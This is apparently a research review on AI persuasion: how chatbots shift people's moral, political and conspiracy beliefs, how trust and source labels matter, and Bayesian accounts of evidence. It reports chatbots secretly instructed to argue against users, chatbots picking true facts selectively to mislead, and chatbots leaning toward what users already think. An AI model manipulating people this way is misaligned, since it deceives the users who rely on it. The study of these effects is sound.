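Overall, about a third of people reversed their judgments. This probably overstates the effect of the arguments. A reversal could be as small as a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", adjacent points on the six-point scale, and some people would have made that move if asked again without any argument. The study had no control group to show how many. Reversals were more common among people who had found the question difficult and, in the switch dilemma, among those who had been less confident.

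It also isn't clear that the reasoning changed anyone's mind, because nobody saw a video in which ChatGPT disagreed without giving reasons. Some of the evidence is consistent with people simply deferring to ChatGPT. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their judgment scored lower than those who didn't on nine of ten tests of cognitive ability, so the people best equipped to follow the argument were the least likely to accept it. They may also have been the best at rebutting it. The pattern didn't appear in the switch dilemma or among the students.

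The difference between the age groups was not quite significant for reversals (p = .08), though older people moved significantly further on the switch dilemma. Age may not explain the difference, since 84% of the students had used a language model before, compared with only 12% of the older people. A machine that writes fluently about ethics might seem more authoritative to people who haven't used one before.

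Before the counterarguments, 27% of Tamura and colleagues' participants approved of pushing the man. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, at least 70% approved after ChatGPT recommended it. The samples and questions differed, but the gap is so large that the recommendation probably had a strong effect, whether or not it came with reasons.

### How highly people rate an AI's moral advice

Most of the evidence is against the idea that people pay little attention to an AI's moral reasoning because they think it is bad. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist column for the New York Times. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 online raters found GPT-4o's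 advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that crowd workers reading quickly may not appreciate an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. They may also be responding to the prose style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about a similar experiment, in which GPT-4 competed with undergraduates.

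However, expert raters weren't clearly less likely than others to prefer the AI's advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed GPT-4's and Appiah's answers to business students, online participants, and a panel of academics and clergy, without saying who had written which. Across all three groups, people preferred the AI's answer 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

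In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 73% of those who hadn't seen any advice would rather get it from a human expert than from an AI. Among people who could read both answers and knew which was which, only 53% preferred the human's. But the two groups answered slightly different questions. The first said whom they would like to ask, while the second said which answer was more useful. Someone could want to talk to a person about her marriage and still find the chatbot's answer more useful.

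As the laptop experiment illustrates, though, high ratings don't show that the reasoning changes people's judgments.

### Borrowing a moral conclusion

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with settling moral questions this way, even when the adviser is right. In an influential 2009 article, Alison Hills argued that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. If the chatbot is reliable and tells the tenant that it would be wrong to report her neighbour, she may come to know this. But she can't explain why it would be wrong, or work out whether the answer would change if the neighbour were overcharging his lodger.

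This matters partly because similar questions will come up again. It also affects what we can conclude about her from her action. If she keeps quiet because the chatbot told her to, she does the right thing, but not out of concern for the neighbour or the lodger.

People may complain when someone takes a moral view on trust, but not when she takes a train time on trust, and Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that this difference is puzzling. If there are moral facts, why shouldn't we get them from experts, as we get other facts? One possible answer is that moral expertise is hard to check. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no similar record of which moral judgments turned out to be correct.

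*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate moral expertise. The program learned to give medical advice from an ethicist's verdicts on practice cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could imitate the one who trained it.

The main reply to Hills is that other things matter besides understanding. What the tenant does affects the neighbour and his lodger, whether or not she learns anything from it. If she is furious with the neighbour about the noise and has a calmer friend with good judgment, she should probably take the friend's word for now and try to understand it later. Refusing to defer would protect her independence but leave the neighbour worse off.

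This is a good reply when the tenant has reason to trust her adviser's judgment over her own. She may have known the friend for years and seen how their advice worked out. But a chatbot may not give her the same answer twice. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the switch 42% of the time and no 31% of the time. Someone who follows whichever answer comes up first leaves the decision partly to chance.

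Researchers could also use Hills's distinction to test whether people learn anything from an AI's moral reasoning. People who understand the reasons should be able to apply them to a new case, while those who have only accepted the AI's verdict should be no better prepared for one than before.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues came close to such a test in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules (*deontological*), and the other from what would produce the most overall well-being (*utilitarian*). People's answers shifted towards the approach their version had taken. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.73 in their inclination to maximise well-being.

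Lyu and colleagues think this shows that people had internalised the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may have just remembered their answers. The second experiment is more relevant because the shifts carried over to opinions about social and political policies, which is hard to explain if people had only memorised verdicts. However, people may still have taken the general principle on trust, since a principle like "do whatever helps the most people" is as easy to accept without reasons as a verdict like "push him".

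### Philosophical arguments for giving to charity

If an AI's moral reasoning adds little to its recommendations, a person's might add little too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent years testing whether arguments written by people can get others to give to charity. His work is a useful comparison because readers don't have to overcome any distrust of machines.

In his early experiments, he wrote in Nautilus, moving stories about children rescued by charities increased donations compared with a passage from a physics textbook, but philosophical arguments never did. He wondered whether he and his colleagues were just bad at writing persuasive arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman invited other people to submit fairly dry arguments that didn't rely heavily on stories or emotion.

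Better arguments increased charitable giving in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), which reports four experiments. In three of them, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. In the other, the money was hypothetical. People who read a story gave about $1 more than those who read a control text, and so did people who read certain arguments. The effect seemed to depend on how much a text engaged readers' emotions, imagination and interest, so a good argument may work partly for the same reasons as a good story.

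Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues later collected 90 arguments and tested five that looked especially promising on 2,161 people. These arguments also raised donations by about $1, according to *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. So reasoning can change how much people donate, but it helps to pick the best few arguments from a large set. An AI that writes one argument for one dilemma, as in the footbridge experiment, may not have produced a persuasive one.

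Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, had more success with Peter Singer's famous argument that if you would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, you should also be willing to help a child who is far away. The researchers added that evolution may explain why we care more about people nearby, and that this gives us a reason to distrust that feeling. The combined argument worked about as well as a picture of a single child in need, a well-tested emotional appeal.

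None of these experiments separates reasoning from facts completely, since an argument for giving usually mentions what donations can do. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) came closer. Some participants read a Singer-style argument, others the measured results of a programme that gives cash to poor people, and others the story of someone who had received the money. All three texts raised donations, and the story raised them most. The facts raised them slightly more than the argument did, but that difference could be due to chance.

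They then gave one group figures showing that the programme was highly effective, and another group figures showing that it barely helped. Both groups donated about the same amount. Vieira and colleagues infer that people weren't responding to the values of the numbers. Perhaps any figures made the charity look serious. Or perhaps readers didn't know what a good result would be, in which case seeing both sets of figures side by side might have made a difference.

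## Trust in the AI as a source

People who say that AI informs them but never changes their minds report accepting its facts, which they have to take on trust, and resisting its reasoning, which they could check for themselves. We might expect an AI's facts to persuade mainly people who trust it, and its reasoning to persuade sceptics as well. Someone who distrusts chatbots has good reason to ignore the statistics they quote, but distrust shouldn't stop her from following a calculation, such as the earlier one about rents and wages.

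### Checking the speaker and the content

This expectation has a basis in psychology. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that because people rely so heavily on what others tell them, they must have evolved ways to guard against error and deceit. This epistemic vigilance is compatible with trust. On a crowded pavement, for example, we trust strangers not to walk into us partly because everyone is watching where everyone else is going.

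Some of this vigilance concerns the speaker. A reliable speaker must know the subject (competence) and be willing to share that knowledge honestly (benevolence). Sperber and colleagues think honesty is usually the bigger worry, because speakers have interests of their own. In their example, you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but trust her less when she is selling one.

People also check the content of a statement. To understand it, they recall some of what they already believe about the subject, and they may notice if the two conflict. The tenant might have guessed that the median rent was $1,800. If the chatbot gives a figure of $1,900, she will probably correct her guess, but if it gives $400, she will probably decide that the chatbot is wrong.

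People are less likely to believe a surprising claim, even when it is true, but an argument can help. Sperber and colleagues imagine two people, Barbara and Andy, who have a mutual friend, Steve. Barbara thinks Steve has a new girlfriend, but Andy would disagree if she simply said so. Instead, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy has either noticed this already or will take her word for it, and it makes a new girlfriend more plausible.

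In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved so that people could produce arguments to persuade others and evaluate the arguments others produce. That would explain why people are much better at finding reasons for their own side than against it. The evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the expectation about AI doesn't depend on it.

### What the theory predicts for AI

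How much trust a message needs depends on what it contains:

- "A rent cap would help tenants" needs the most, because the tenant has only the chatbot's word for it.
- "Evictions fell by a fifth after a neighbouring city capped rents" needs some, because she has to take the figure on trust.
- The calculation about rents and wages needs almost none, if she already knows how fast each is growing.

Most of what AI persuaders write resembles the claim about evictions. Barbara's remark shows how such a claim could persuade a sceptic. Andy trusts her about the trips to New York even though he doesn't trust her judgment about the girlfriend. Similarly, the tenant might think a chatbot shouldn't tell her how to vote and still believe its eviction figure.

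The reported gap could still arise, because the facts people ask for may be easier to accept than the conclusions chatbots argue for. A tenant who opposes rent control will seldom find that a rent figure conflicts with her beliefs, but an argument for rent control will. She also has less reason to wonder about motives when a chatbot answers a question about prices than when it urges a policy on her. Whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions may have something to sell, even though the chatbot itself does not.

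People may also barely check a fact if nothing depends on it. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true. If they were distracted then, they tended to remember false statements as true. This seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read and only then reject it. But when later researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. People who accept an AI's facts may therefore trust it less than they seem to, because they may just not care much whether the answer is right.

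### The same message with a different label

The most direct way to test whether trust matters is to keep a message the same and change who people think wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model wrote the message, another read that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label.

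On average, support rose by 9.7 points out of 100. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (plausible range −0.8 to 2.9). It rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. All three groups judged the message about equally accurate.

This rules out a large effect but not a modest one, since 2.9 points would be about 30% of the average change. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who didn't believe the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Older people did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

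Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so that the messages could change people's views. People with firmer opinions might look harder for a reason to dismiss a message's author.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people who firmly believed either a conspiracy theory or something else that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All talked with GPT-4o, which tried to change their minds with facts and evidence, but some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the "expert" label nor a more human tone made a significant difference.

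People don't necessarily assume that an "expert" is human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the participants whose partner was labeled an expert clearly described that partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also report that the data favoured a model without the label and tone by more than 500,000 to one. This comparison removed six terms at once (the label, the tone and their combinations), so the evidence against an effect of the label alone is much weaker. If each term contributed equally, the odds against each would be about nine to one, which is still good evidence.

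The labels in these experiments show that an AI has no special authority that a human expert lacks. People may have judged the content and ignored the source, or they may have trusted the AI and the human expert equally and deferred to both. Either would produce the same result, so researchers have to study people who don't trust the source to find out how much the persuasion depends on trust.

### People who trust AI less

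Before their conversations about conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they "generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". They combined one of their later experiments with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Each extra point of trust on this scale was associated with 2.1 points more persuasion (plausible range 1.1 to 3.2).

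People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, but the conversations also persuaded people with below-average trust. Those one standard deviation below the average still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points more than the control group did. Each additional point of trust went with 2.1 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the effect would vanish only about five points further down the trust scale, which is almost certainly below the scale's minimum.

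However, the researchers didn't assign trust at random. People who trust AI may be more agreeable in general, or may have learned from experience that its answers are usually right. Someone who gives AI a low trust rating may also still believe some of what a chatbot tells them. For example, they might be wary of AI companies and what they do with personal data, but still expect ChatGPT to give the correct melting point of steel.

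Costello and colleagues also looked for signs that people were weighing evidence. About 12 days after the conversation in one of the 2024 experiments, they asked participants how willing they were to change their beliefs in response to evidence. The beliefs of people who scored one standard deviation higher had moved 3.7 points further. This fits better with people evaluating the evidence than with people deferring to the AI, but some may have described themselves as open-minded because the conversation had changed their minds.

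### Warning people that the AI is against them

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) experimentally changed how much people trusted the AI. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three exchanges.

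Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that added true information about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

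Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (plausible range 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

This is good evidence that trust in the source contributes to persuasion, because participants were randomly assigned to see the warning. Another group read a more general warning that AI systems may be biased and aren't definitive sources of truth, and it reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning. This suggests that people care more about an AI's motives than its competence, as Sperber and colleagues would expect.

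About three quarters of the effect remained, but trust may account for more than the quarter that was lost, because the stronger warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.1 standard deviations. Most people probably still believed that ChatGPT would get its economic figures right, even if they thought it favored the other side.

People also wrote more and argued back more after the stronger warning, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought they might use the warning as an excuse to stop paying attention. Doubts about the speaker seem to have made them examine the argument more closely, or at least look harder for objections. So the persuasiveness of an AI's reasoning depends more on trust than the simple prediction implies, since people decide how critically to read it partly based on who is behind it.

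### When a human label worked better

An experiment on health contradicts the finding that labels don't matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory. Participants thought they were talking to either an AI or a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). To make the human partner believable, the researchers added spelling mistakes and delays, and ran the experiment only during office hours.

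Belief fell by about 13 points with the human label and by 7 with the AI label. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to see a machine as neutral and not to worry about losing face in front of it. Participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

None of the supposed humans was a medical expert, so people can't have preferred them for their competence. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference. But people rated their partner's neutrality after the conversation, and people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to call their partner fair.

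The human label's advantage may be overstated because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person, about a third of those who would otherwise have been in that group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 hadn't changed their views at all, the average fall with a human label would have been about 9 points, close enough to the 7 points with an AI label that the difference could be due to chance. If they had changed their views as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average fall would have been about 11 points, and the label would still have mattered.

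Boissin and colleagues found no effect of the label even when they left out people who suspected an AI, so the exclusions can't fully explain why the two results differ. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, and that they pay more attention to the source when their health is at stake. Either explanation could be true. But even with the AI label, the conversations reduced belief by almost 8 points compared with a control group, so distrust made the AI less persuasive but didn't eliminate its effect.

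### Suspicion of AI and what people say about it

de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, report a more general kind of resistance. Their language models debated with people and changed the views of both participants and audiences. But people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments.

It is hard to know whether suspecting an AI makes people harder to persuade, or whether they may suspect an AI because they find the argument weak or oddly worded. In the GPT-4 debates described earlier, Salvi and colleagues found that people were more likely to think easy-to-read text came from a human, and were no better than chance at recognising opponents who really were human. An argument that is hard to follow could therefore arouse suspicion and persuade badly, even if the suspicion itself did no harm. In those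 debates, people who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's side.

Earlier research on attitudes to computers is also mixed. People tend to judge a program's mistakes more harshly than a person's, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. This would explain why quiz takers became warier of Claude after noticing it make a mistake. But other experiments have found *algorithm appreciation*, where people prefer a program's judgment to a human's.

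The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists several experiments in which an AI label lowered people's opinion of a message. For example, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a health authority, and they judged arguments labeled as AI less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human. In one experiment, though, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its author as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

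Much of this research measures what people think of a message rather than whether it changes their opinions. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger warning lowered people's ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been by 0.31 standard deviations, while its effect on their beliefs was 0.22. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but people may discount an AI's influence more in their ratings than in their beliefs. If so, some people who say an AI's reasoning has never moved them are reporting their opinion of AI, not its effect on their views.

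### Accepting a statistic without checking it

The evidence suggests that people rarely adopt an AI's conclusion about a conspiracy or a policy just because the AI states it. In the conspiracy conversations, most of the effect disappeared when the AI said the theory was false without giving evidence and reasoning. People who distrusted AI changed their views nearly as much as others did. People therefore seem to have evaluated the AI's case more than they deferred to it. But that case consisted largely of facts they hadn't checked, and they must have taken many of those facts on trust.

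Accepting even a single statistic involves both the reader's own judgment and trust in the source. The tenant can judge how plausible the eviction figure is, but she relies on the chatbot for its accuracy.

Plausibility and trust can be combined using probability. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is nine times as likely to make this claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the claim should then multiply her odds that it is true by nine. If she had thought it 50% likely, her odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. The table also shows a chatbot that she trusts less and a claim that she would have thought only 5% likely, such as that evictions stopped altogether.

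| How much likelier the chatbot is to make the claim if it is true | Claim she thought 50% likely | Claim she thought 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times (trusted) | 90% | 32% |
| 2 times (doubted) | 67% | 10% |
| Equally likely (no trust) | 50% | 5% |

Suppose a person trusts a chatbot that makes two claims, one plausible and one surprising. She accepts the plausible claim but still doubts the surprising one. If she didn't trust the chatbot, neither claim would change her mind, however good the argument built on it.

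This would explain why an AI can persuade people who distrust it, though less than it persuades others. A tenant who is fairly suspicious of the chatbot may still go from 50% to 67% confidence in a plausible claim, and an AI's case often contains dozens of claims. It would also explain how an AI can mislead people who are paying attention, because unless they look up a false figure, they can only check whether it sounds about right.

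## Whether it is reasonable to accept an AI's facts and discount its arguments

People who believe an AI's facts but give little weight to its arguments may be behaving sensibly. The case for doing this goes roughly as follows:

1. A capable language model can argue well for either side of most disputed questions.
2. So a good argument from it is weak evidence about which side is right.
3. People can check facts, and true facts that favour the wrong side are harder to find than good-sounding arguments for it.
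4. So people should change their minds more in response to an AI's facts than in response to its arguments.

### The case in numbers

Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 30% chance that a rent cap would reduce evictions in her city. Her odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. By Bayes' rule, a message from the chatbot should change them like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this message if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

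The chatbot has instructions to argue for the cap, and it gives her a convincing argument that contains no new facts. A model this fluent might produce such an argument 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. So although she found the argument convincing, it should raise her odds only from 0.43 to 0.45 (0.43 × 0.95/0.90), which moves her probability from 30% to 31%.

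Suppose instead that it tells her evictions fell after a neighbouring city capped rents. The chance of such a fall was 90% if caps reduce evictions and, say, 30% if they don't, since evictions might have fallen for some other reason. Her odds should triple to 1.29, a probability of 56%.

On the same assumptions, an unconvincing argument should affect her more than a convincing one. The model would fail to produce a convincing argument 5% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so an unconvincing argument should halve her odds and lower her belief in the claim from 30% to 18%. The Polish voters who moved away from their own candidate after a chatbot defended him without facts may have reasoned this way.

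The percentages are invented, and the result depends mainly on how often the chatbot could have sent the same message if the claim were false. Bayes' rule does not favour facts over arguments as such. If the chatbot could make a convincing argument for a false claim only 30% of the time, the argument would be slightly better evidence than the eviction figure.

### Why being convinced might be weak evidence

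The blogger Scott Alexander defends ignoring some good arguments in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and thought it was clearly right. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.

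Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. He reasons that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence. In the tenant's example, this would mean replacing the 90% with 95%.

She can try something similar with the chatbot by asking it, in a new conversation, for the best case that a cap would *not* reduce evictions. If that case convinces her just as much, at least one of the two has a false conclusion, and she should give both little weight.

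But Alexander's story gives little support for trusting facts over arguments, because the cranks persuaded him partly with what looked like overwhelming evidence. His experience is a reason to be wary of one-sided cases in unfamiliar fields, whether they consist of facts or reasoning. He also limits the policy, and still trusts his own judgment on most subjects.

One objection to discounting an AI's arguments is that for many false claims, a clever person with ordinary resources couldn't produce a convincing argument, as dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguments give weak evidence, not zero*. The conspiracy experiments partly support this, since GPT-4o was much worse at promoting a conspiracy theory when it had to be accurate.

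The quiz in which Claude argued for randomly chosen answers gives a rough idea of how often people are right to be convinced. People working alone got about 70% of the answers right, so when Claude argued against the answer someone would have given, it was right about 30% of the time. Claude's arguments changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.2% of questions when it argued for the right answer, and right answers to wrong ones on 15.1% when it argued for a wrong one. Since it argued for each equally often, about 45% of the changes were for the better (12.2 out of 27.3). This estimate ignores anyone who moved away from Claude's answer.

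Being convinced by Claude should therefore have raised a typical quiz taker's confidence in Claude's answer from 30% to about 45%. That is a bigger increase than in the tenant's example, perhaps because Claude's messages contained facts as well as reasoning. But 45% is still less than half, so people would have done slightly better by keeping their first answer.

When a person argues fluently about housing, that is at least some sign that they understand it. De Wynter and Yuan found that the models they tested could keep up a persuasive debate without showing that they could judge the quality of an argument or tell whether it had supporting premises. Fluency was therefore a poor sign of understanding in those models, though newer ones may do better.

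### True facts that mislead

The third premise becomes doubtful once the chatbot can choose which facts to mention. Suppose ten cities have capped rents. In each city, evictions had a 90% chance of falling if caps reduce evictions and a 30% chance if they don't, regardless of what happened in the others. Suppose also that everything the chatbot tells the tenant is true.

| What the chatbot reports | What she should then believe |
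|---|---|
| A fall in one city, which it picked at random | 56% |
| A fall in one city, which it picked because evictions fell there | 31% |
| Falls in three cities, which it picked at random | 92% |
| Falls in three cities, which it picked because evictions fell there | 41% |

Even if caps do nothing, the chance that evictions fell in at least one of the ten cities is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A chatbot looking for such a city will almost always find one, so the fact it reports is no better evidence than its argument was. If the chatbot hand-picks three such cities, the tenant's confidence that caps work should rise to 41%, but it will rise to 92% if she thinks the cities are a fair sample.

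Selected facts can still be strong evidence if there are enough of them. If the chatbot could name eight of the ten cities, she should be more than 99% sure, because that would be very unlikely if caps did nothing. But she seldom knows how many cities it had to choose from.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the same point with a coin. It comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, the coin is 89% likely to favour heads. If the speaker instead chose to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance that it favours heads is only 6%. So the listener has to consider both the statement and how the speaker chose it.

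Economists have studied what happens when listeners accept a speaker's facts and discount the arguments. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who can hide information about a product but can't lie about it. The buyer assumes that anything he hides is bad. Suppose products have quality scores from 1 to 10. A salesman with a 10 will reveal it, so the buyer takes silence to mean at most a 9. Then a salesman with a 9 will reveal that too, so that the buyer doesn't assume something worse, and so on down the scale. In the end the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

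This depends on the buyer being able to tell that the salesman is hiding something, which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The tenant should treat the three hand-picked cities the same way. But she doesn't know how much the chatbot left out, and it may have had thousands of studies to choose from. The chatbot also doesn't face anything like the advertising laws or product demonstrations that keep Milgrom's salesman honest.

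Even a listener who correctly allows for a persuader's motives may end up doing what the persuader wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who can choose how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. The judge initially thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

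So the judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't deceived, but the evidence doesn't help her, because she makes 30 mistakes, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor, however, gets 60 convictions instead of none.

### Which parts the tenant can check

Facts are also harder to check in practice than the third premise suggests. The tenant could look up the eviction figure, but usually she won't, and in the experiments with expert persuaders people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Suppose the chatbot knows only about the neighbouring city and, if evictions didn't fall there, says half the time that they did. The chance that she hears about a fall is then 95% if caps reduce evictions and 65% if they don't. Hearing about one should raise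 her confidence that caps reduce evictions from 30% to only 39%, rather than 56%.

But she can check some reasoning completely, such as the calculation about rents and wages. The 90% in the original example was the chance of a convincing argument for a false claim. If she knows the premises are true and can verify every step, the chance that the conclusion is false is close to zero, whoever wrote the argument.

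Few political arguments are like that. To decide whether fewer evictions justify a cap, she has to weigh them against new building, owners' rights and much else, which she can't do by calculation. A chatbot could also mislead her with valid arguments, by giving her five sound reasons for the cap and leaving out five equally sound ones against it.

A better rule might be to ask whether she can check each part of a message, and how easily the chatbot could have produced that part if it were wrong. She would then accept the calculation, be suspicious of the hand-picked cities, and look up the eviction figure if her vote depended on it. She would often end up trusting reasoning more than facts.

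### Whether the AI has a side to defend

The argument so far assumes that the chatbot had to defend the cap. Another Yudkowsky essay, *The Bottom Line*, contrasts a "clever arguer" with a "curious inquirer". There are two boxes, and exactly one contains a diamond. The clever arguer works for whichever box's owner pays more, writes at the bottom of the page that this owner's box has the diamond, and then fills in reasons above. The curious inquirer examines both boxes before writing a conclusion. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because it depends on how the boxes look, while the arguer's is evidence only of who paid more.

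A chatbot could be in either position. Suppose the tenant asks whether a cap would reduce evictions, without indicating what she hopes to hear, and the chatbot weighs the evidence and says yes. If it gets such questions right 70% of the time, it had a 70% chance of saying yes if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Her confidence in the claim should rise from 30% to 50% before she reads any of its reasons. If the chatbot had been told to defend the cap, the same answer should not change her confidence.

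It is therefore reasonable to learn a lot from an AI in everyday use but resist one meant to persuade. A user may find it hard to tell which she is dealing with, because she usually can't see the chatbot's instructions. In the eight-week experiment on economic policy, people used a chatbot that was secretly arguing against them. Chatbots may also lean towards what the user already thinks, as they did in conversations about controversial topics and charitable giving. An answer that agrees with her is weaker evidence if the chatbot would have agreed anyway.

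### The price of ignoring every argument

If the tenant is wrong about rent caps and ignores every argument, she will stay wrong. The quiz results imply that listening to Claude would have raised overall accuracy if it had argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, instead of half the time as in the experiment. An honest assistant that is right on three questions out of four would have raised accuracy from 70% to about 76%.

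Alexander admits this drawback. He thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong and make others willing to consider it. He is glad that a few people take arguments seriously while most remain cautious.

People may also be tempted to discount only unwelcome arguments. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing everything you dislike on the grounds that someone selected it. Yudkowsky thinks that if an argument annoys you, you probably know the subject and have already heard the best points on your own side. In that case you have no reason to think the speaker is hiding more points in your favour, so the unwelcome fact counts as much as before. Suspicion makes more sense when you are new to a subject and have heard only one side.

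Hearing both sides helps. Courts rely on two opposing lawyers, each with a motive to present whatever the other leaves out, and Yudkowsky considers this almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. The tenant could do something similar by asking one chatbot to argue for the cap and another to argue against it. But many policy questions have more than two possible answers. A debate over whether to cap all rents could leave out other options that might be worth considering, such as a cap that exempts new buildings or a subsidy for poor tenants.

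### Changing what known facts seem to show

An AI can also persuade someone without giving her new facts, by offering a new interpretation of facts she already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives the example of an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth company. The investor knows that the first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before taking this record into account, she considers every probability of success from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

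If all the companies have the same probability of success, the investor should put the sixth's chance at 4/7, or 57%. But someone who wants the investment to go ahead can claim that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count. The estimate then rises to 4/5, or 80%.

This story also seems to fit the facts better. Two failures followed by three successes had a 1.7% chance if the entrepreneur's abilities never changed, and an 8.3% chance if they changed after the second company. An investor who prefers whichever story makes the record more likely will choose the one in which the abilities changed, even if the other is true and someone else has explained it.

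The persuader chose the turning point after seeing the results, and the investor should allow for that. There were four places to put it. Averaged over all four, the record had a 3.8% chance of happening if there was a change at some point. That is 2.3 times the chance if there was no change, rather than five times. An investor who thought such changes were rare might then reasonably stick with 57%.

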